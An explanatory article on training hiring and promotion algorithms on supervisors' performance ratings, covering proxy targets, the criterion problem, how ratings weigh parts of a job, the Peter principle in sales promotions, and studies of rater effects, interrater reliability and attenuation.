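# Job performance ratings as training targets for hiring and promotion algorithms

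## How a performance rating becomes a training target

Employers use software to sort applications, shortlist staff for promotion, set pay, assign work and sometimes select people for dismissal. Some programs follow rules written by a person, such as a rule that every applicant must hold a driving licence. Others score each person with a statistical model built from the records of people who have already done the job. A human resources (HR) algorithm is a model whose scores employers use for any of these purposes.

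Anyone who builds a hiring or promotion algorithm has to choose a recorded outcome for it to predict. An obvious choice is the performance rating, a grade that a supervisor gives each employee, usually once a year. Most large employers already have years of ratings on file, and a rating seems to measure directly how good someone was at the job.

### From past ratings to a ranked list

The usual method is supervised learning, which builds a predictive model from examples with known answers. HireVue, a large seller of video interviews and pre-hire tests, explains publicly how it produces its scores in its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025). The statement illustrates supervised learning with recordings of people saying "cat" or "dog". Someone labels each recording with the right word, and after enough labelled recordings, the software can tell which of the two words a new speaker has said.

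Hiring can follow the same method. For example, a retail chain that has hired 2,000 store managers might want help choosing the next ones.

1. The chain digs out the résumé that each of the 2,000 sent in and turns it into numbers: years in retail, degree or no degree, count of past employers, distance from home to the store.
2. It looks up the rating that each manager's supervisor gave after the first full year, on a scale from 1 to 4, and joins it to the résumé.
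3. Software searches for the formula that gets from the résumés to the ratings with the least error.
4. The chain runs the formula on new applicants, sorts them by predicted rating and interviews those at the top.

Let *x*ᵢ be the numbers from manager *i*'s résumé and *r*ᵢ that manager's rating. A standard version of step 3 picks the formula *f* that minimizes the sum of (*r*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ))² over all 2,000 managers. The sum includes only ratings and predicted ratings, so if a supervisor gave a 3.4 to someone whose work deserved a 2.6, a prediction of 3.4 counts as perfect and a prediction of 2.6 counts as a mistake.

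The target is the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict, which here is the first-year rating. True performance is the whole contribution the employer cares about. For a store manager, that includes sales and costs, but also whether a deputy learned enough to run another branch and whether customers came back. No single record captures all of this, so the chain uses the rating as a proxy, a recorded measure that stands in for true performance. The distinction would not matter for labels like "cat" and "dog", where the label and the truth are the same thing.

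Step 2 is harder than it looks. Peter Cappelli, a professor of management at the Wharton School, told the school's journal, Knowledge at Wharton, that companies tend to store performance data and applicant data separately, and to throw out the applicant data once they have hired someone. Applicants whom the chain turned away never received a rating, so the training data doesn't include them.

Cappelli also said that a generation ago a hiring manager might have had five scores for each candidate, from an intelligence test, a personality test, a structured interview and so on, and could explain a choice by pointing to them. An HR algorithm combines these, and anything else in the file, into one number. Cappelli allowed that this number might well predict better, but it is harder to work out what drives it.

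### Where the rating comes from

*What Do Performance Appraisals Do?* (Cappelli and Conyon, 2016) cites a 2010 survey which found that 91 percent of employers worldwide used annual appraisals. Calls to abolish them recur, but *New approaches to dealing with performance management* (2023) attributes some of these calls to fashion and argues for fixing appraisals instead.

Cappelli and Conyon studied the performance ratings of some 4,400 managers, nearly all of them running stores, at an American retailer with over 50,000 employees from 2001 to 2007. Once a year, each manager's supervisor filled in a form with ten categories. Six were fairly objective, such as the store's financial results against its budget. Four were matters of judgement, such as how well the manager worked with others and lived up to the company's values. The supervisor then combined the ten into one overall score between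 1 and 4, giving each whatever weight seemed right. The company kept only the overall score, so a data scientist could not have trained a model on the six objective categories alone.

At many firms, managers of neighbouring teams then hold a calibration meeting, where they compare their proposed ratings and adjust some so that a 3 means roughly the same thing in every team. The rating on file may therefore differ from the one the supervisor first proposed. Some employers also fix in advance what share of staff may receive each grade. The retailer Cappelli and Conyon studied had no fixed shares in those years, but they could not tell whether informal norms had a similar effect.

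Ratings affect employees' pay and careers. At the retailer, employees rated one point higher were about 14 percentage points more likely to be promoted in a given year and about 5 percentage points less likely to be dismissed. A full point is a large difference there, since the standard deviation was 0.38. Raises and bonuses also rose with the rating. Supervisors know this when they fill in the form, which is one reason a rating can reflect the supervisor's interests as well as the employee's work.

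Cappelli and Conyon compare the supervisor to a referee who makes up the rules as the game goes along. Supervisors tell people what to do, change their minds during the year, and then judge how well it went. Two store managers who behaved identically could fairly end up with different ratings if the supervisor had told one of them to take time away from selling to train a subordinate. Cappelli and Conyon count this in favour of supervisors' judgement, because nobody else knows what the instructions were. But the instructions are not in the résumé, so for someone training a model this part of the rating is noise, however fair it is. The choice of year also matters, because one year's scores at the retailer accounted for only 33 percent of the variation in the next year's.

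### What vendors train on

Instead of performance ratings, an employer can train a model on sales, tenure (how long people stayed), its own past hiring decisions, or membership of a hand-picked group of "top performers". Companies keep their models and staff records private, so it is hard to tell how common each of these is.

The most systematic attempt is a review of vendors' websites by Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*. They began with 322 companies, most of them from a list of the best-funded recruiting start-ups. They dropped companies that had no English-language site, did not assess applicants at the screening stage, had no evident predictive technology or disclosed too little to classify, which left 18 vendors. In April 2019 they went through everything on each site, including white papers and webinars, and noted what each assessment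 predicted and from which data.

Fifteen of the 18 vendors offered assessments that they built or adjusted for the individual client. Eight built them on data about the client's own past and current employees. These vendors generally let the client decide what to predict. Raghavan and colleagues list performance reviews, sales numbers and retention time among the options, but give no count for each. The procedure for a test or a game differs slightly from the retail chain's, because current employees have to take the test or game themselves so that the vendor can link their answers to their job performance.

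Other vendors did not use the client's staff data. Their experts picked the competencies that a job seemed to need, and the software scored applicants on each and combined the scores into a measure of "fit". A trait like "grit" cannot be measured directly either, so the vendor has to check its score against some other psychological test.

A good share of the vendors that disclosed anything offered performance ratings as a possible training target. The review doesn't support a broader claim, because it leaves out models that employers build for themselves, most of the vendors in it were small, and it is now more than seven years old.

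Training on past hiring decisions is even less visible, but Berg and Johnston (2025) describe a similar case in *AI in human resource management*, an International Labour Organization (ILO) working paper. A large multinational found that the candidates its system rated highest were not the ones its managers preferred. The developers asked hiring managers to write down why they had chosen or rejected people, and retrained the system on the answers. A model built that way predicts whether a manager would approve of a candidate, regardless of whether the candidate goes on to do well.

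Public sources conflict on whether HireVue trained its models on top performers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, reported in *Consumer Cases* that the company said it had built its models on data from top performers. Fakori (2019), in *AI*, an article summarising research on AI in personnel management, criticised the company for doing so. Someone replying on HireVue's behalf beneath that article said the company had trained on current staff at every level of performance since 2013. Yet in an undated help page, HireVue still describes its assessment as a comparison with "top performers for the same position", then explains that the training data were trained analysts' ratings of interview answers. The product may have changed, or the marketing may have been imprecise. Either way, a vendor's website is weak evidence of what its models predict, and the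 2019 review had no other evidence to use.

According to its 2025 statement, HireVue has 19 language models, one for each competency such as adaptability or communication, and trains its scoring on expert raters' evaluations of answers to similar interview questions. The scoring uses only the words of an answer, not the speaker's face or voice. HireVue's *The science behind AI scored* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' scores and those of trained human raters, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly together. This is close agreement about interview answers, but it does not measure how well the people who gave them later did the job. HireVue (2025) also trained models for a companion tool that estimates which competencies a vacancy calls for, using more than 10,000 job descriptions and, in part, ratings that a language model produced and psychologists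 reviewed.

This vendor's interview score now has as its target a judgement that trained people make about a recorded answer, instead of the supervisor's rating. Job performance can still play a role later, because the statement suggests that customers compare interview data with how their hires turn out, which requires some measure of performance.

### What counts as a good employee

Tambe, Cappelli and Yakubovich give the best-known account of why employee performance is hard to use as a training target in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Resources Management* (2019), which draws partly on a workshop with the heads of workforce analytics at 20 large American corporations. They ask why data science has done so much for marketing and so little for personnel departments. A marketing model can be trained on whether each customer clicked, but there is no agreed measure of how well an employee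 performed. Most jobs have several aspects and depend on other people's jobs, so it is difficult to separate one person's performance from the group's. Appraisal scores, the measure firms use most, have drawn criticism over their validity (whether they measure performance at all), reliability (whether a second rater would give the same score) and bias.

They add that employers have little data. An employer may have one data point per employee, while an advertiser collects millions of clicks. The last obstacles they list are fairness, accountability and how staff react.

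Fakori, summarising the argument, suggests training on objective measures instead, such as who gets dismissed for poor performance. The retailer's records give some reason to doubt that dismissals are objective. Both dismissals and resignations there were associated with low ratings, so a model trained on dismissal or tenure would still learn part of the supervisor's opinion. Sales figures depend less on that opinion, but they miss any work other than selling that the supervisor asked people to do.

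Raghavan and colleagues point out that subjective evaluations and skewed histories trouble ordinary hiring at least as much, so the argument is not a case for leaving hiring to managers. Cappelli called much current HR practice "so lousy" that improving on it might not be very hard. Cappelli also co-wrote the retailer study, which concluded that appraisals are informative because scores varied widely between people and supervisors did give low ones. Here "informative" means only that the scores differed between employees and correlated with how the company later treated them. The study could not test whether the scores matched true performance, because the retailer had no better measure to compare them with.

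Berg and Johnston set out a test that an HR department could apply before buying a system. They ask about the system's objective (what it is meant to achieve, and whether that can be measured), its data (whether they are sound and suit the objective) and its programming (how it gets from the data to a decision, and whether its users can follow the steps). They conclude that the objective is the main problem, although public criticism of recruitment software has mostly focused on the data. One of their examples is a 2024 pilot at the Treasury Board of Canada that aimed to find candidates with a "growth mindset". The software transcribed interviews and scored people on how often they used words such as "growth" and "learning".

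Their paper reviews other people's studies and cases, so it cannot show how often an ill-defined objective ruins a system in practice, and they concede that human interviewers have the same difficulty. But the order of their questions is useful for the retail chain. The chain wants to find good store managers, and it has defined this objective as finding "applicants with a high predicted rating". The rating is therefore both the objective and half of the data. Another 2,000 résumés with ratings would help the chain predict more accurately who gets rated highly, but would not show whether those are the managers it wants.

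## What a single rating leaves out of job performance

Even a fair and attentive supervisor has to reduce a year of someone's work to one number. At the retailer that Cappelli and Conyon studied, the overall score combined ten categories. A model trained on that score would have learned only about the combination, even if every supervisor had judged all ten categories perfectly.

### The criterion problem

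Personnel psychologists faced this difficulty decades before anyone trained software on ratings. To find out whether a selection test worked, they had to compare people's scores with a measure of their later job performance, which they call the criterion. The ideal measure, the "ultimate criterion", would record a person's total contribution to the organisation's goals, but Campbell and Wiernik (2015) write in *The Modeling and Assessment of Work Performance* that "no such indicator exists". Psychologists call the search for the best available substitute the criterion problem.

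Suppose the retail chain judges its store managers by profit against budget. One manager spends the spring teaching a deputy to run a branch, but the profit figure doesn't reflect that work. Psychologists call this deficiency, because the measure omits part of true performance. At another store, profit jumps when a new housing estate opens opposite, though the manager has changed nothing. This is contamination, where something other than true performance affects the measure. Ten more years of profit figures would average out some of the luck, but they would still omit the work of training the deputy.

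Campbell and Wiernik describe a consensus, formed since the 1980s, that performance means the things people do that contribute to the organisation's goals. Results such as sales count as performance only if the person controls them almost entirely. On this definition, someone has to decide which actions serve the goals, and a goal like "making a profit" is too vague to settle it. Part of the criterion problem is therefore a decision for the employer, which a data scientist can't make from personnel files.

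### The parts of a job

Most researchers divide performance into three broad kinds of behaviour. Rotundo and Sackett's *The Relative Importance of Task, Citizenship, and Counterproductive Performance to Global Ratings* (2002) defines task performance as work that helps produce a good or provide a service. Citizenship performance helps the organisation by contributing to its social and psychological environment, for example by helping a colleague or volunteering for an unpopular shift. Counterproductive performance is voluntary behaviour that harms the organisation, such as theft or bullying.

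Campbell and Wiernik cite evidence that counterproductive behaviour and citizenship are separate and have different causes. For example, a manager who covers for every sick colleague may also bully the cashiers.

John Campbell's longer list came from Project A, a United States Army study. Its researchers developed more than 100 performance indicators for each entry-level job in a sample, and collected data on two cohorts of 10,000 soldiers at three points in their service. Five dimensions described the new soldiers' performance well, and the same five reappeared across army occupations and in a cohort three years later. Campbell and colleagues then adapted the model to civilian work, where they identified eight dimensions. The right-hand column below applies these eight to the store manager.

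| Campbell's dimension | Example for a store manager |
|---|---|
| Tasks specific to the job | Deciding how much stock to order |
| Tasks common to many jobs in the organisation | Following the fire-safety procedure |
| Written and spoken communication | Explaining a new returns policy to staff |
| Effort | Staying late to finish a stock count |
| Personal discipline | Turning up on time and claiming honest expenses |
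| Helping colleagues and the team | Lending two cashiers to a neighbouring branch |
| Supervision | Coaching a deputy |
| Management and administration | Drawing up the rota and the budget |

Campbell held that these dimensions overlap so little that ranking the same employees on each one would probably produce a different order. If so, a chain's store managers have no single overall ranking until someone decides how much each dimension counts.

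### The case for a general factor

Viswesvaran and Ones, in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance* (2000), give the best argument that a single score can still represent job performance reasonably well. Their argument rests on a project Viswesvaran completed in 1993. Personality researchers had collected every adjective for character in the dictionary, on the theory that language has a word for any difference that matters. Viswesvaran similarly collected performance measures from published articles and found 486. Two people independently sorted these into ten dimensions. Viswesvaran then pooled the correlations between the dimensions from more than 300 studies.

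All the correlations were positive, and the dimensions shared over half of their variance. People who did well on one dimension tended to do well on the others, just as people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds. Psychologists call this kind of common element a general factor. Some of it could be halo, a rater's tendency to let one overall impression affect every score, but Viswesvaran and Ones conclude that much of it is real. They suggest that cognitive ability and conscientiousness help people with nearly every part of a job.

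The general factor in job performance helps anyone training a model on overall ratings. A model that finds people with more of this factor will find people who are, on average, somewhat better at most things the employer wants, including things nobody recorded.

How far that goes depends on the size of the overlap. Suppose the general factor accounts for exactly half of the variance in output and half of the variance in helping, and that the two have nothing else in common. Their correlation is then 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the chance that the better producer of two randomly chosen workers is also the better helper is

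1/2 + arcsin(0.5)/π = 2/3.

The employer therefore has to choose between the better producer and the better helper in one pair out of three. Viswesvaran and Ones themselves write that the dimensions are not redundant and that the right level of detail depends on the purpose. They say the general factor might suit a theory of motivation, while someone developing a theory of customer service should look at how people deal with customers.

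### Two workers and one score

In one such pair, worker A scores 5 on own output and 2 on helping colleagues, while worker B scores 4 on both. If output has weight *w* in the overall rating and helping has weight 1 − *w*, A receives 5*w* + 2(1 − *w*) and B receives 4 whatever *w* is.

With equal weights, B is ahead by 4.0 to 3.5. With 80 percent on output and 20 percent on helping, A is ahead by 4.4 to 4.0. A ranks higher whenever output gets more than two thirds of the weight. The supervisor has judged both workers correctly, but their ranking depends entirely on the weights, which aren't recorded on any form.

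A model trained on the 80/20 rating learns to give higher scores to applicants who resemble A. The training data contain only the combined ratings, 4.4 and 4.0, and nobody can recover the separate scores from them, since a worker with 4.5 for output and 4 for helping would also receive 4.4. This doesn't mean the supervisor's ordering is wrong, since an employer whose staff work alone might well want A.

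Rotundo and Sackett used a method called policy capturing to test how supervisors weigh the parts of job performance. They wrote profiles of invented employees that varied in task, citizenship and counterproductive performance, and managers in five jobs gave each profile an overall rating. They then ran a separate regression for each manager to estimate the weights that manager had used, whether or not the manager could have stated them.

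The managers' weights fell into three clusters. One group gave most weight to task performance, another gave most to counterproductive behaviour, and the third gave large and equal weights to both. No cluster gave the most weight to citizenship, which suggests that B would fare poorly. The managers' demographic characteristics did not explain the differences in their weights.

Rotundo and Sackett summarise earlier studies in which helping counted for more. In a 1994 study by Motowidlo and Van Scotter, task performance explained 13 percent of the variance in overall performance beyond what citizenship explained, and citizenship explained 11 percent beyond task performance. In a 1999 analysis by Conway, the path coefficients, which measure each part's separate link to the overall rating, were 0.48 for technical performance, 0.31 for dedication to the job and 0.21 for helping and cooperating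 with others. A split of 80 to 20 is therefore an illustration, not a typical figure. Some studies also found that supervisors gave more credit for citizenship to people who were already good at their own tasks. If so, no fixed set of weights describes the rating.

Invented profiles have an obvious weakness, because they supply all the facts, while a supervisor in a real store has to notice the helping before giving it any weight. The spread between managers is still a problem for the retail chain, because its file of 2,000 ratings has only one column, and the supervisors who filled it in probably used several definitions of a good store manager.

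### Help, delay and luck

Helping a colleague is hard to record because the results appear in the colleague's figures. If B spends an hour a day sorting out A's difficult orders, A's output score includes some of B's work (contamination), while B's score omits it (deficiency). A model trained on the two records would favour people like A, who may do less well in a team with nobody like B. The Rathenau Instituut (2020), a Dutch institute that studies technology and society, gives a similar warning about AI assessments that compare applicants with an organisation's most successful employees. It notes that it is easy to underestimate how much people working behind the scenes contribute to someone else's high performance.

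A rating also misses results that appear after the rating year ends. A deputy whom a manager trained in the spring may not run a branch for another two years. A manager who cancelled all training would have lower costs this year and the same rating or a better one.

Viswesvaran and Ones cite a 1989 review that found little evidence that workers' performance rankings change over time, which would make any single year a fair sample. But ratings at the retailer changed a good deal from year to year, which could reflect changes in performance, a change of supervisor, or noise. Even stable ratings could leave out part of the job, since a manager who neglects training every year could get the same good rating every year.

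People also get unequal chances to do well. One new manager might take over a thriving store and another a store that the chain will close in eighteen months. Supervisors can allow for this in their ratings if they know about it and choose to. They may also see much more of some employees than of others, and Viswesvaran and Ones list this opportunity to observe among the influences on ratings.

### Sales figures and the Peter principle

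Employers can use records such as sales, output counts and absences instead of supervisors' ratings. But Viswesvaran and Ones report a 1987 argument by Hunter and Hirsh that such records suffer even more than judgements do from deficiency (missing parts of the job) and contamination (reflecting things other than performance). For example, a supervisor can take into account that a salesperson works in a failing store, which sales figures don't show.

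Sales work is a good test of this because few jobs have clearer records of performance, which is partly why Benson, Li and Shue (2019) studied sales workers in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*. Their data came from a company whose software calculates salespeople's pay, and covered 38,843 workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011. It included 156 million transactions, each linked to the people who received credit for it.

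Even sales revenue is an incomplete measure of performance. Firms usually assign each salesperson a territory, a set of products or a type of client, and these assignments can affect revenue. Among workers at the same firm in the same month, one at the 75th percentile brought in about 11.5 times the revenue of one at the 25th, and differences in skill are unlikely to account for all of that. Benson and colleagues could not see the profit margin on a sale, so they could not tell whether a salesperson had given a large discount or bargained hard. They chose not to measure performance by pay, partly because commissions can arrive long after the work that earned them. They argue that revenue is fairly hard to fake, whereas workers could inflate a count of collaborators by swapping credits.

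Benson and colleagues mainly asked whether good sellers make good managers. The Peter principle, from a satirical 1969 book, holds that employees rise until they reach a job they cannot do. Benson and colleagues use a more precise version, in which firms promote people who excel in their current job over people who would manage better.

To test it, they measured management by each manager's effect on subordinates' sales. They modelled the logarithm of a worker's monthly sales as a sum of effects for the worker, the manager, and the firm in that month, with an adjustment for length of service. They estimated a manager's effect, or "value added", from workers who had served under more than one manager. It is positive if those workers sold more under this manager than they usually did, so a manager gets no credit for inheriting a strong team.

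The firms promoted 1,553 of the workers. Doubling a worker's sales relative to colleagues was associated with a 32 percent higher chance of promotion in a given month, and being the top seller in a team roughly tripled the chance. But a manager who had sold twice as much before promotion lowered each subordinate's sales by about 6.1 percent.

That comparison includes only people who got the job. Weak sellers who were promoted anyway may have had an unusual talent for management that their bosses could see. Benson and colleagues therefore looked for people who had barely qualified for promotion, using months in which a firm happened to promote many workers on other teams. If a firm cared only about finding good managers, it would hold everyone to one standard, and these borderline managers should perform about equally well whatever they had sold. Instead, on a scale where the average manager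 scores 0, those from the bottom third of sellers scored 0.62 and those from the top third scored −0.50. Each estimate is imprecise, but the difference between them is statistically significant (p = 0.004).

The study also partially measured teamwork by counting the colleagues with whom a worker shared credit for each order. This count had a correlation of only 0.19 with sales. Among workers with equal sales, those who shared credit with more colleagues were less likely to be promoted, and "lone wolves" who never shared it were more likely. Yet the collaborators who were promoted seem to have been better managers. Benson and colleagues call this result suggestive because it is not statistically significant in the borderline comparison.

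Finally, they estimated what would happen if each firm promoted the team member with the highest predicted value as a manager. Subordinates' estimated sales were about 30 percent higher than under the managers the firms chose. A firm would probably gain less than that, because the estimate doesn't account for people who sell hard to win a promotion. Salespeople who had outsold the colleague who got the job were about 23 percentage points less likely to be in the data a year later, after adjustment for their own rank and sales. Firms may knowingly give up some management quality to keep salespeople working hard. Consistent with this, firms whose managers ran larger teams put less weight on sales when choosing whom to promote.

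Benson and colleagues don't report that any of these firms based promotions on an algorithm, but an HR algorithm that ranks staff for promotion by their current results would favour the same people. Many employers rate staff separately on "potential" because management may need different skills, as Shue (2022) explains in *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*. Benson and colleagues' study has a small criterion problem of its own, because it uses subordinates' sales as a proxy for good management. They checked whether former star sellers made up for their subordinates' weaker sales by keeping good staff or building larger teams, and found no sign that they did.

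### A company that could not define a good employee

An employer can avoid choosing weights by picking out some excellent employees and letting software find what they have in common. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) is based on two years of observing developers as they built a hiring model for a large international organisation. The developers had wanted to rely on data and keep recruitment experts out of the system, but they ended up combining machine learning with expert judgement.

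Berg and Johnston retell the case of a multinational that retrained its system on managers' written reasons. They attribute the problem partly to the system's "inability" to identify "what defines a good employee". The company finally chose simpler linear methods over neural networks so that people could follow how the model reached a score.

*Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019), an earlier paper, describes what appears to be the same company and explains how it derived its definition of a good employee from appraisal scores. The company, called "MultiCo" in the paper, sold consumer goods, had almost 200,000 employees and received more than 10,000 applications a year for 100 trainee places in Europe. Its HR managers picked 40 top performers by their appraisal scores. These 40, and more than 350 trainee candidates, played computer games designed to measure traits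 such as assertiveness and recorded answers to interview questions. The vendor's algorithm extracted the traits of the 40 and gave each new applicant a percentage for how closely the applicant's traits matched theirs.

In the pilot, human assessors tended to choose extraverts, but the 40 employees were less extraverted than the average employee. The HR managers took this as evidence that the assessors were biased. They may have been right, but the appraisals could also have missed something that extraverts contribute, or 40 people could have been too few to show a pattern. The pilot's results could not show which explanation was correct.

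Once the system was running, managers began to object to it. One sales manager wanted to hire an intern who had already done well in the team, but the intern's score of 30 percent was an obstacle. Another manager worried about "cloning people". Some applicants with a 92 percent match failed to impress the human assessors. Another applicant accidentally bypassed the algorithm and received an offer, although his scores would have ruled him out.

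In spring 2019, the analytics manager presented the latest results, and an HR manager asked whether the AI assessment worked at all. The analytics manager asked in return whether the human assessment worked. The HR manager replied that either one could be failing, since the two clearly did not match.

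## How much of a rating reflects the rater

Supervisors who weigh the parts of a job differently will rank the same staff differently. They may also be strict or generous with everyone, like one employee more than another, or see only part of what an employee does. The retail chain's file has one rating per manager, so the chain can't separate these effects from how well the manager did. Researchers can separate them, at least roughly, when several people rate the same worker.

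### Splitting a rating into parts

Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rating that rater *j* gives worker *i*. Then

*r*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *p*ᵢ + *b*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *m* is the average of all ratings, and *p*ᵢ is how far raters in general place worker *i* above or below that average. The rater effect, *b*ᵢⱼ, reflects rater *j*'s habits or interests, such as leniency towards everybody or a liking for this worker. The random error, *e*ᵢⱼ, covers slips and passing moods. If these parts are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings, so a researcher can express each one as a percentage of the total.

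In this model, "performance" means only what raters agree on, so it leaves out anything that none of them noticed and includes any mistake they all make.

*Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) reports correlations that illustrate the split. Its larger sample was 22,420 managers who took part voluntarily for their own development. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on leadership, technical work and dealing with people, and the managers rated themselves.

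- When different raters scored a manager on different dimensions, the average correlation was 0.15. These scores have only the manager's general standing in common.
- When different raters scored the same dimension, it was 0.21, so sharing a dimension adds 0.06.
- When one rater scored different dimensions, it was 0.81, so sharing a rater adds 0.66.

That leaves 0.13 for random error. On this rough count, raters account for about two thirds of the variance and the managers being rated for about a fifth. The general factor in job performance can't explain the 0.81, because a manager who is good at everything should get high scores from different raters too.

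### Studies with seven raters

In *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) fitted a statistical model to ratings of two samples of 2,350 and 2,142 managers, with each manager rated by the same mix of seven raters. Rater effects accounted for 62 percent of the variance in ratings in the first sample and 53 percent in the second. The managers' performance, both general and on particular dimensions, accounted for 21 and 25 percent, and random error for 11 and 18 percent. Bosses also shared a small part of their outlook with one another, as did subordinates.

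Hoffman and colleagues suspected that these shared outlooks mattered more. Their model allows two bosses to share an opinion of a manager that the subordinates don't hold. Averaged over two samples, individual raters accounted for 55 percent of the variance in ratings. The rater's role accounted for 22 percent, nearly three times the share Scullen and colleagues had found. Performance on particular dimensions accounted for 7 percent and general performance for 3.5 percent. Hoffman and colleagues argue that the earlier method overstates performance's share when people in different roles hold strong and overlapping opinions.

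The 3.5 percent depends partly on how the model labels agreement between bosses and peers. The shared opinion of bosses correlated 0.86 with the shared opinion of peers. Hoffman and colleagues' model counts that overlap under the rater's role, though others might call it performance. Everything that more than one rater sees adds up to almost the same total in both studies, 32 percent for Hoffman and colleagues and 31 percent for Scullen and colleagues.

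In *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues (2020) criticise Hoffman and colleagues for picking two raters per role at random and labelling them "rater 1" and "rater 2". A different draw might have given different results, and the labels hid which raters had scored more than one manager. Jackson and colleagues kept track of every rater and estimated all the effects at once, in two British samples of fewer than 400 managers each. They attributed only 4 to 17 percent of the variation in scores to individual raters, 31 to 58 percent to the rater's role and 27 to 39 percent to general performance. These figures describe scores averaged over many questions, and in some cases over several raters, which removes some of the noise.

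This result depends on having raters in several roles. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues reanalysed the same data, looking at supervisors separately. Supervisor ratings alone are closer to what most employers have on file. At a manufacturing firm, rater effects accounted for about 70 percent of the variance in scores on single dimensions, and general performance for 29 percent. Even in overall scores averaged over raters, rater effects and general performance accounted for about equal shares.

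They attribute the jump to the missing role effects, since without them every other effect makes up a larger share of the total. But removing the role effects from the earlier figures for that firm would raise the raters' share only from 17 to about 36 percent, so part of the jump remains unexplained.

### How far two supervisors agree

Most research on ratings uses a simpler measure, interrater reliability. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) defines it as the correlation between two raters' scores for the same workers, when both raters hold similar positions and had the same opportunity to observe similar behaviour. In the model above, it is the variance of *p* divided by the variance of *r*.

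For years, the standard estimate of the reliability of supervisors' overall ratings was 0.52. It came from *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996), which pooled 40 studies. One of those studies, of almost 10,000 people at 79 companies, supplied about three quarters of the sample. A later analysis of European studies also found 0.52.

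Supervisors' ratings agreed much more with their own earlier ratings than with other supervisors' ratings. Salgado and Moscoso note that the 1996 analysis estimated the stability of a supervisor's ratings over time at 0.81. Much of the disagreement between supervisors must therefore come from lasting differences between them, since careless ratings would change from one occasion to the next.

Salgado and Moscoso collected 224 samples and separated them by the purpose of the ratings. Supervisors give research ratings only for a study, while administrative ratings help decide pay, promotion and similar matters. Interrater reliability was 0.61 for the research ratings and 0.45 for the administrative ones. HR algorithms usually learn from administrative ratings because those are what employers have, so 0.45 is a better guess for the retail chain than the 0.52 researchers have usually assumed.

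The most recent of these estimates is higher, at 0.65. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) obtained it in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* by pooling 132 samples with a method that keeps very large studies from dominating the average. They found a reliability of 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other jobs, and they advise against using any single average. They also examined the purpose of the rating, but their abstract reports a difference only between types of job, so the evidence for a gap between research and administrative ratings comes from Salgado and Moscoso's analysis.

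Differences between the studies may explain why reliabilities of 0.45 to 0.65 are higher than the 21 and 25 percent that Scullen and colleagues attributed to performance. Scullen and colleagues looked for agreement between bosses, peers and subordinates, and people in different roles agree less. Hoffman and colleagues cite earlier average correlations of 0.40 between raters in the same role and 0.22 between raters in different roles. The studies with seven raters also used scores on separate dimensions, and Salgado and Moscoso found that supervisors agree more about overall performance. Everyone rated in those studies was a manager, and Zhou and colleagues' figures suggest that raters agree less about managers.

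### Reasons to bend a rating

Some disagreement is deliberate. Salgado and Moscoso review many studies in which administrative ratings were more lenient than research ratings and showed more halo. Supervisors may care less about accuracy than about motivating people or staying on good terms with them, and what they believe a rating is for affects the rating they give.

Leniency does harm mainly when some supervisors are more lenient than others. If all of the retail chain's supervisors added 0.4 to every rating, the order of the managers would stay the same, at least until the best ones reached the top of the scale. But if only one supervisor added 0.4, an average manager in that area would overtake a good manager elsewhere. At the retailer that Cappelli and Conyon studied, 0.4 was slightly more than one standard deviation.

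Leniency can also bunch people together near the top of the scale, which is called range restriction. When everyone gets a 3 or a 4, small differences of opinion between two supervisors can change the ranking, and the correlation between their ratings drops. The large study that supplied most of the data for the 0.52 figure found correlations of about 0.5 between raters. Salgado and Moscoso corrected these for range restriction and got 0.64 and 0.69.

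Some motives push ratings down. A supervisor whose bonus depends on the team's results loses out when another department promotes the team's best member, and can make that less likely by rating the person a 3 instead of a 4. Economists call this talent hoarding. It is a particular problem for a promotion algorithm because the underrated employees are the ones it should identify.

Employers that ask colleagues to rate each other can't assume honest ratings either. Two colleagues who want the same promotion each gain by marking the other down, and two friends can agree to mark each other up. Adding raters would help if these motives cancelled out, but not if all the raters had the same motive, for example because they were all competing with the person they were rating.

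### What disagreement does to a correlation

Disagreement between raters usually makes a hiring test or an HR algorithm look less accurate than it is. Suppose a model's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with *p*, the part of the rating that raters agree on. The employer can only compare the scores with actual ratings, which also contain rater effects and random error. If these have nothing to do with the scores, they increase the variance of the ratings without increasing their covariance with the scores. The correlation therefore shrinks:

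observed correlation = true correlation × √(interrater reliability)

Psychologists call this attenuation. The table applies the formula to a true correlation of 0.50.

| Estimate of interrater reliability | Reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Salgado and Moscoso, administrative ratings | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Viswesvaran and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Zhou and colleagues, managers | 0.57 | 0.38 |
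| Salgado and Moscoso, research ratings | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Zhou and colleagues, all jobs | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Zhou and colleagues, other jobs | 0.68 | 0.41 |

Researchers often use the formula in reverse, dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the reliability to estimate the true one. An observed correlation of 0.34 becomes 0.51 if the reliability is 0.45, but only 0.42 if it is 0.65. A vendor therefore has a reason to prefer a low estimate of reliability, because it makes the vendor's test look better.

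Calling the corrected figure "true" overstates what it measures. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024), in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, point out that it estimates the correlation with the average opinion of an infinite number of similar raters. If none of those raters would notice that a manager trains deputies well, the correction still leaves that skill out.

The formula also fails if rater effects are related to the model's scores. If a supervisor gives higher ratings to graduates of one university, and the model gives those graduates extra points, the favouritism makes the observed correlation too high. The correction then raises it further.

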